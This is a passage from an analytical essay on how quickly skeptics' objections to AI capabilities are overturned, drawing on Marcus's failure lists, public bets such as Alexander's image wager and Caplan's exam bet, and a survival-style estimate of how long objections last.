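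About half the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share rose each year. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. A reader of such an abstract could easily mistake a failure of GPT-4o for something AI still cannot do.

Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. Negative findings probably still go out of date faster. Bowman points out that developers deliberately preserve what earlier models could do and have every reason to fix what those models got wrong. Later models will therefore usually pass the tests an earlier model passed, and often pass those it failed.

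None of these audits repeated the old tests on new models, so it is unknown how often the old findings still hold. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, rightly points out that a model's age alone does not show that a finding is obsolete. If a weakness has persisted for years, a paper about an old model may still describe the newest one accurately.

Bowman also points out that a model will score zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong, however capable it is, and that similar models will do badly too. A critic who builds a new test this way for each generation of models can report terrible scores indefinitely. Objections based on such tests will not narrow or fall as models improve, so a forecaster should leave them out of the count unless the critic also says how hard the failures were to find.

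### The AI effect

Critics may also change their objections because they don't want to accept what the old ones now imply, that machines can think. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979) described critics who answered each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking. If this pattern, known as the AI effect, is strong, objections will keep moving to whatever machines can't do, and they won't help predict what machines will do next.

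The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of this idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they became interested when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the best human players at the board game Go. People discussing the news seemed defensive and began talking about what AI couldn't yet do.

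Santoro and Monin drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do to some degree, such as using logic and language, remembering, and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and holding beliefs. They checked the division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

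About 800 other people then read an article, half of them one called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. But they did not rate logic, language and the other shared attributes any lower, which surprised the researchers.

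The remaining studies tested whether reading about any non-human thing with human-like traits would have the same effect, and whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and gone along with it. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explained the result. In the last study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing produced it.

The effect could be real but small. With 400 people in each group, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's ratings vary) is enough to be statistically significant. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened by news of AI progress.

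These experiments give only indirect support to the idea that critics change their objections for psychological reasons. Participants said what they thought was essential to being human, but they were not asked to forecast what AI would fail at or when it would succeed. The result also differs from Tesler's remark, because people still valued logic even though machines had it, and put more weight on other things.

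If critics behave like these participants, news of AI progress will mainly change what they choose to talk about. An essayist who once complained that models couldn't reason might instead write that they have no beliefs or feel no love. Several of the distinctive attributes resemble items on Turing's 1950 list of things machines supposedly could not do, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure them. Publicity alone could cause this change of topic, since participants responded to just a mention of progress.

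Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes the same pattern among people who follow AI closely in his essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2024). Scientists in the 1970s sometimes suggested that a computer able to beat people at chess would be truly intelligent, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people called it brute-force search. He says much the same happened with Winograd schemas, although he wrongly names one of OpenAI's GPT models as the winner instead of a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa. He expected that AI would write a publishable scientific paper within a few years and that this would convince nobody of anything.

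Alexander suggests three explanations and endorses all of them. Imitating intelligence may be easier than anyone thought. People may be too proud to grant intelligence to a machine. Intelligence may also always consist of parts that look unintelligent once somebody understands them. Any single milestone looks to him like a cheap trick, but dismissing the whole series looks like shifting the goalposts.

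Yudkowsky explains some of the dismissals more charitably. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue won, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than it looked. On this view, it was reasonable to give chess less weight as a sign of intelligence after the match.

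Critics dropped chess as a test after the machine had won, so it makes little difference to a forecaster whether they did so out of pride or sound reasoning. But Alexander chose examples that fit his pattern and does not compare them with milestones that did change people's minds, so his essay can't show how common the pattern is.

### Late news can still help

A signal that comes too late for an AI researcher may still be early enough to help someone else. A hospital manager who last tried a chatbot in 2023 could learn a lot from a critic who now says that models usually get a diagnosis right but miss rare diseases. The model that prompted the criticism may be 18 months old, and its successor may already diagnose those diseases correctly. But the hospital has yet to decide whether to buy the software or retrain its staff, and the criticism can still inform those decisions.

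The manager can also correct for some of the delay. If a paper names the model it tested, the manager can date the findings to that model's release instead of the paper's publication. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it. But Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half the randomised trials naming a model did not specify the version. Knowing the version also would not help if an objection changed because the critic lost interest in diagnosis and turned to the meaning of empathy.

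Yudkowsky's comparison with a fire alarm suggests that late signals can also make it easier for people to act together. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people in groups stay put because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so everyone can leave without embarrassment.

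If a famous critic withdrew an objection, that might likewise give managers and officials permission to act on what specialists already knew. Yudkowsky expects no such moment for general AI because he thinks people will dispute every sign until the end. But people can agree about a single task, as when even Gary Marcus co-wrote a paper declaring the Winograd challenge defeated.

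## The case that the central objections have held

Marcus could agree that models had beaten the Winograd challenge without giving up his main criticism of neural networks, which dates from 1998. Other skeptics similarly say that their outdated examples only illustrated a broader claim about how the machines work, which they think still holds. If they are right, their objections can keep narrowing without any change in what they believe. Checking this requires asking what result would count against each broader claim, and whether the person making it has said so.

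### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1964 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus evaluated the AI programme of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who headed it, wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus accepted that the programs could solve certain kinds of problem, but thought they had revealed nothing about intelligence. RAND released his report despite vigorous objections from Newell and Simon.

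In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could handle only two. The other two required things that people do and programs did not, such as tolerating ambiguity. He argued that progress on them would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, the two difficult types included chess, translation between natural languages, and proving theorems for which no mechanical procedure exists.

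Chess became the best-known part of the dispute. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes a June 1966 magazine piece that reported Dreyfus's view that no computer could yet play a decent game, and joked about a ten-year-old who had beaten the leading program. The next year Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat Dreyfus himself. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books found neither game very interesting, and the child's win the less interesting of the two. The games didn't settle much, because Dreyfus's reported view was only about the computers of the day, and a program that beat him could still be a weak player.

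Judged by the tasks he named, later results overturned Dreyfus's larger claim. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, was a digital computer, and language models also run on digital chips. These models translate well, and in November 2026 one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

Dreyfus's defenders can say that he was criticising one method, symbolic AI. An essay he wrote with his brother Stuart (Dreyfus and Dreyfus) contrasts it with a rival school that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Today's language models descend from that rival school, and nobody produced fluent translation with handwritten rules. On this reading his criticism held up well, but it was of little use for predicting when computers would translate, because they learned to do it another way.

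Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also reached a mixed verdict on Dreyfus. They classed him as a non-expert but were impressed that he had been right, often for the right reasons, that the field was too optimistic and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. They also thought he had pushed his conclusions too far and had not foreseen that researchers would develop new methods. In their view, AI researchers in 1965 had reasonable grounds for ignoring an outsider but would have done better to take him seriously.

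One reader of their case study replied that Dreyfus was a "baseline predictor" who always gave the same answer, so there was nothing to learn from him. That seems too harsh, since he explained which activities would cause trouble and why. But he would have given the same answer in 1966 and 1996, and a forecaster needed to know that those years were different.

### Forecasts that came too soon

Dreyfus was arguing against people whose own forecasts were poor. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took forty. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that when such promises failed, official reports in the United States in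 1966 and Britain in 1973 found great enthusiasm but lacklustre results, and governments cut funding for the field.

Speech recognition also took much longer than optimists predicted. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on it, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and his colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. He says it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. In a collection of his public predictions from 1997 onwards, Bill Gates variously expects speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. An optimist who says "a few years" every year gives a forecaster as little information as Yudkowsky's experts who always say "fifty years".

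In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton had combined a claim about reading scans with advice about jobs, and people who doubted the advice were right, even though software reads some scans very well.

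AI agents are the latest example. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport concludes in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this did not happen. Agents had become good at programming, but they had made no comparable progress in other kinds of work. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus told Newport that the underlying technology would never deliver what companies had promised.

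Skeptics were right about 2025, at least outside programming. The claim that AI will never do these things is much stronger, and METR's results in software already count against it. In older cases, such as chess programs and speech recognition, the technology arrived decades later than predicted, so skeptics were right to doubt the dates but wrong if they said it would never work. Like a list of mistaken pessimists, though, these examples can't show how often such forecasts fail.

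### Errors far from the training data

Marcus claims that neural networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and tend to break down on inputs that don't. He writes in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that he has been making this argument since 1998. An interview with him in the same magazine describes one of the original experiments, in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received but showed them only even numbers, written in binary. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but not odd ones.

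An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the part of the network that produces the last digit never had to produce a 1 in training. Given 1111 (15), the network tends to answer 1110 (14). A child who understood the task would not make this mistake. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus says the theory he drew from these errors has basically held true ever since.

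The experiment was a good test because Marcus knew exactly what his networks had been trained on. Outsiders don't know this about current models, whose training data covers a large part of everything people have written. A contributor to the online discussion *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* points out that if "inside the training distribution" includes anything a model could form by recombining existing texts, it is hard to say what lies outside. A critic can always decide after a model fails at a task that the task was outside the distribution.

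The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be counted for or against Marcus, because nobody had defined beforehand how to measure a problem's distance from the training data. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof could be considered far from any training example, since nobody had found one since the hypothesis was posed in 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which a defender of Marcus could call recombination.

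Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and gave several reasons for thinking it would not generalise. One was that Alpöge had guided the work for months and current AI could not have done it alone. This is a weak general objection, though it may be true of this proof. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

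His argument about checking is stronger. The work relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far that looks right. He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which didn't lead to much outside chess. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software.

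Some of Marcus's narrower claims have not held up. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (2025), he cited a study in which models fell far short of solving Olympiad problems. About three months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. He would call this a change of example. His underlying claim that models don't reason reliably can survive it, but only because "reliably" isn't tied to a specific success rate.

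His other long-standing complaint is that models invent facts. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he argued that AI would not eliminate white-collar work because too many of those jobs depend on getting the right answer. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers some theoretical support for the complaint. It also describes asking three popular chatbots for the title of one researcher's dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong answer.

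The paper argues that ordinary training would produce such errors even if the training data contained none. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so if it hasn't learned the date, it can only guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Many benchmarks then reward guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Penalizing wrong answers would remove that incentive, so the theory explains why the problem has lasted without implying that it is permanent.

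In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from 13 November 2026, Marcus still describes models as unreliable and poor at following instructions. He acknowledges an argument that they are improving, but replies that they may not improve fast enough to justify the money invested. His objection is by then partly financial, and so is the mistake he admits, which is that high valuations lasted longer than he expected. He doesn't name a result in either of his November posts that would make him give up the general claim. He was more exact in *Math is hard* (2023), where he wrote that 70% accuracy would be great for basketball free throws but was no good for multiplication. A similar figure for following instructions would make his complaint testable. His published lists of specific failures, and his bets on them, are easier to score.

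### When replacing a test is fair

Skeptics who change their tests often have a good reason. In the early 1900s, a German horse known as Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and the horse failed. It had been responding to small movements that people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst's test was harder than the earlier ones, but it was a fair way to check whether the horse could do arithmetic.

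Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who, like AI models, can't explain how they reached an answer. Riley (2026) says in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that he and Mitchell both used to like one AI test and now have mixed feelings about it.

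Some invented numbers show how a pass can lose its value. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and the skeptic believes that one without it would pass only 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability rises to 69%:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Then someone finds a shortcut that lets models without the ability pass 60% of the time. With 0.6 in place of 0.1, the probability that a model that passed has the ability falls to 27%. The skeptic is right to want a better test, even if the shortcut was discovered only because a model had passed.

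But the skeptic needs more than the model's pass to show that it used a shortcut. Pfungst showed that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A researcher can test a model similarly by changing details that shouldn't matter. If the model scores 90% on the original questions and 55% on the altered ones, the first test was a poor measure. If it scores 88% on the altered ones, the skeptic should accept the result. Either way, the original pass should stay on the record, because the model did perform the task, and often that is all an employer or a forecaster cares about.

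Some replacement objections can't be tested this way. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) accept that chatbots use language about as well as people, and attribute their remaining limitations to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. A robot could provide the body, but there is no agreed test for awareness.

### A name for many technologies

The linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. The researchers who coined the term in the 1950s wanted a label that would unite several unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces or generate text. She says grouping these programs creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. Luccioni and LaCroix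 (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, also think the term does not refer to anything coherent, and warn that people who protest against AI as if it were one thing reinforce the companies' hype.

No benchmark score could count against a claim about what a word refers to. But Bender also says that the systems are all separate and "purpose-built", which can be checked. That is true of a chess engine and a face-matching program, but it no longer describes the leading language models well. The same family of models translates, writes software and proves theorems, which once required three different systems. The models may rely on special tools such as Lean for some of this work, but the models themselves are general.

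Her point about definitions still helps anyone collecting objections, because "AI can't do this" may refer to a chatbot, an agent with tools, or software from ten years ago, and each could give a different result. Each objection should be recorded with the system the skeptic meant.

### Work that is hard to check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt much of what AI companies predict, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. A faster way of discovering drugs, for example, still leaves years of clinical trials. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argued that even a transformative technology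 can be a normal one.

Kapoor and colleagues' objection about capability concerns tasks where success is hard to verify. They agree that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with a clear right answer, but they see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds. This matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most of the tests behind those forecasts use tasks that are easy to check. Marcus makes a related point about mathematics, but Kapoor and colleagues have built a test for theirs, a project called CRUX that gives agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the first papers the agents produced. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models.

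This objection is the easiest one here to turn into a forecast. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the claim that agents can't do open-ended research will be wrong, and it will be clear roughly when it became wrong. Acceptance decisions aren't enough to test the claim that the gap is "growing". A gap can widen while models improve at both kinds of task, and repeated rejections would look the same whether or not the papers were getting better. Scoring the quality of each paper would show whether they were improving, and might do so before any paper was good enough to accept.

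METR's researchers graded AI-designed evaluations this way and noticed an improvement before any design was useful to them. But reviewers may expect more as agents improve, and reject papers in 2027 that they would have accepted in 2026. Mixing in papers by people, without telling reviewers which are which, would help keep the standard fixed.

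## How long published lists of failures and wagers lasted

Marcus's general thesis is hard to score, but anyone can retest the failures he published on a newer model. He published the first long list in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from the previous year, continued whatever text it received. Given "I have four plates and put one cookie on each" and the start of a sentence about the total, it produced "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When a prompt added a trophy to two already on a table, it gave the total as five. When a prompt described a speaker who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos, it gave the speaker's fluent language as Creole.

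Marcus reported that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one attempt to the next. It sometimes answered correctly, matching Athens with Greek and Shanghai with Mandarin, but its accuracy on a small benchmark he made was 20.6%. His objection was therefore about unreliability from the start, although he concluded from it that researchers should consider investing in other approaches.

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) presented a second list of failures. In one prompt, someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a bad cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half.

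In June 2022, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts (*My Bet*, 2022). It solved between five and seven of the nine, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. It now gave the right count of four cookies and suggested taking the legs off the table, but it still got the location of some keys left in a pub wrong. In March 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts correctly.

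Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds, and the critic finds something slightly less trivial. He allowed that Marcus might be right that such models lack some human quality, but he thought the examples couldn't be evidence of it, because the next model corrected each of them "within a year or two". He retested the GPT-2 prompts 29 months after Marcus published them, though people had already reported success with some of them on the original GPT-3 in 2020.

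In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He said the models still had all the general problems he and Davis had named, such as poor physical and social reasoning. He also complained that OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access. They had tried only about 150 prompts on GPT-3, through an account a stranger lent them.

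Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new one had become worse at others. When Davis ran the full set, the improvement was smaller and the new model did worse on some prompts. Retesting only failures also lets lucky answers count as progress. A model that is right half the time on every prompt will solve about half of its past failures on a second try, and it has a 34% chance of solving at least four out of six. Luck is a poor explanation for the GPT-2 list, however, because at GPT-2's 20.6% accuracy, the chance of solving five or more of the nine on a second try is about 2%.

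The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, defends the lists as scientific tests of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, not as benchmarks or long bets. A later model's success doesn't change what a failure showed about the earlier one. That is a fair defence of publishing the lists, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect the failures to last.

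Marcus and Alexander agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting GPT-4, and Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same. According to *Open Thread 228*, Marcus saw a 10% chance of reaching general AI without a new paradigm, and Alexander saw a 40% chance. Neither would have been surprised if new failures had replaced the old ones.

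### Two quicker cases

In February 2025 Marcus reported errors in ChatGPT's responses to several requests. When he asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, it left some states out. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd tried the requests on o1, which OpenAI offered for $20 a month, and saw none of the mistakes Marcus had found. It listed all 50 states, though Todd thought the figures probably still contained errors. A model that avoided the specific failures was therefore already available when Marcus reported them.

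Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun thought that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would therefore never learn it. By March 2023, GPT-4 could easily answer questions of this kind. A defender could say that GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. That matters for LeCun's theory about learning from text alone, but not for whether a model could do the task he named.

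### A bet on five pictures

Alexander's June 2022 post also explained a wager. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew the requested things but mixed up how they went together. For example, it might put the lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A reader called Vitor thought that solving them required an internal model of the world and called them "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

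Alexander (2025) gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The prompts included a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its beak. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

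By September 2022 Alexander had claimed victory, based on results from Google's Imagen, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). After readers objected, Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to judge the pictures, and they passed only the cat in a top hat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited.

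| Date | Model | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 by Alexander's count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader was more generous and counted four of the five scenes as correct. Alexander, who had been wrong once already, let the bet run its full three years. GPT-4o then produced all five scenes on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

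The standard was easy in one respect. A model that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would have a slightly better than even chance of getting it right at least once in ten pictures. The bet therefore tested whether models could do the task at all, and a model might have passed long before it was reliable. GPT-4o's five first-try successes suggest that it was well above the minimum needed to pass.

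### An economics exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics and reported in January 2023 that it had earned a D. It scored 31 out of 100, according to Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Barnett, who then studied AI trends at Epoch AI, challenged Caplan to a bet. Caplan, who had won 24 bets in a row, accepted.

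In *AI Bet*, Caplan bet Barnett $500 at even odds that an AI would not get an A or A-minus on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett would choose the AI, which could take each exam once, and Caplan would mark its answers as he marked his students' papers.

Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post, though knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. To check, he gave GPT-4 his latest undergraduate exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that it scored 74 out of 90, again an A. The Guardian reported that April that Caplan thought his chances of winning the bet were slim. The two results overturned the claim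 that had prompted the bet, but didn't settle it, because its terms call for six exams.

The same month, the economist Steven Landsburg gave GPT-4 questions from his own exams at the University of Rochester. It scored 4 out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. The older ChatGPT had scored zero. Since GPT-4 got an A from another economist, whether the objection "AI can't pass economics exams" held depended on whose exam was used.

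### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The largest of these wagers is still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 30 December 2024) lists ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier essays on what general AI should be able to do. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four of the ten tasks are things one might expect of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two are expert work: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer. The last four, which are at the limit of human ability, are writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and converting published mathematical proofs into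 a form that a computer can check. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he can't win unless AI produces at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery.

Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, but both promised to donate their own amount to charity whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities. In an ordinary bet, those odds would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site were far more confident about single tasks, with a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and 90% for converting proofs.

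At the end of 2025, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task but not four of the ten. Marcus had correctly forecast that no single system would solve more than four that year. In September 2026, Marcus still put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

That count comes from Marcus, one party to the wager, and is probably too strict. He counted what AI had already solved, but the judges are to decide whether a task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it. The video-game task did still look hard that summer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience, though developers have since released stronger models.

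The Riemann proof in November is relevant to two of the tasks. It shows that a model can help produce computer-checked mathematics on an enormous scale, which is close to what the proof-conversion task requires. But that task requires converting all 20 of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. The discovery task allows "little or no human involvement", and Marcus stressed that Alpöge had shaped the work throughout. If the judges agree, the proof won't count as the Nobel-quality discovery. So the bet could easily remain open for another year even as models complete most of the individual tasks.

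### How long the objections stood

The table below dates each objection from its publication. For a list of prompts, the end date is when a model first got all the retested prompts right.

| Objection | Published | Model that failed | Overturned | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine everyday prompts | January 2020 | GPT-2 | March 2023, by GPT-4 | 38 |
| Six everyday prompts | August 2020 | GPT-3 | March 2023, by GPT-4 | 31 |
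| Object on a pushed table | January 2022 | None reported | March 2023, by GPT-4 | 14 |
| Five detailed pictures | June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | June 2025, by GPT-4o | 36 |
| Economics midterm | January 2023 | ChatGPT | March 2023, by GPT-4 | 2 |
| Table of US states | February 2025 | GPT-4o | Already, by o1 | 0 |
| Eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | None reported | Standing in September 2026 | More than 20 |

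The six finished cases lasted a median of 22.5 months. This figure is biased downwards because it leaves out the one objection that nobody has overturned, a wager that is still open. An objection published in January 2026 can be among the finished cases today only if it lasted less than a year, because any that will last five years haven't had time to finish. Counting the wager as if it had ended at 20 months doesn't remove the bias, and lowers the median to 20 months.

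Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as somebody observed it. Three of the seven objections fell within 14 months, which leaves 4/7, or 57%, standing. The ten-task wager leaves the count at 20 months without having fallen. Three objections remain, and one of them falls at 31 months, so the share standing becomes

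4/7 × 2/3 = 38%

The share first drops below half at 31 months, so that is the median. It is more than eight months longer than the median without the wager.

With so few cases, the median depends on how one counts them. Treating the wager as ten separate objections, none yet overturned, raises it from 31 months to 36, but also splitting the 15 prompts lowers it to 29. If a list counts as overturned once a model solves most of it, the median is 18 months without the unfinished wager and 22 with it. Treating the economics exam as unfinished, because two A's don't meet the terms of Caplan's bet, leaves the median at 31.

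The end dates are also test dates, so models may have succeeded earlier. They may have handled the GPT-2 prompts well before March 2023, and Imagen 3 arguably met the terms of the picture bet six months before GPT-4o did. For these cases, the table gives the longest time the objection could have lasted. Landsburg's exam has no later score, so it contributes no observation time, and it would be wrong to record it as having stood from April 2023 until now.

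GPT-4 accounts for four of the six overturned objections. Their lifetimes of 38, 31, 14 and 2 months differ only because the critics wrote at different times before its release. Caplan's objection lasted 2 months because he happened to publish it shortly before a much better model came out, not because it was weaker than the GPT-2 list, which lasted 38. To estimate how long a new objection will last, a forecaster may therefore learn more from the date of the next big release than from the median age of old objections.

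### Famous failures

A company might fix a failure because it is famous. OpenAI's staff could read Marcus's articles, and a model trained on his prompts with the right answers might repeat those answers without being any better at the underlying task. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the picture bet but says he had always thought it was a stupid bet, because developers can build extra training data for any known problem.

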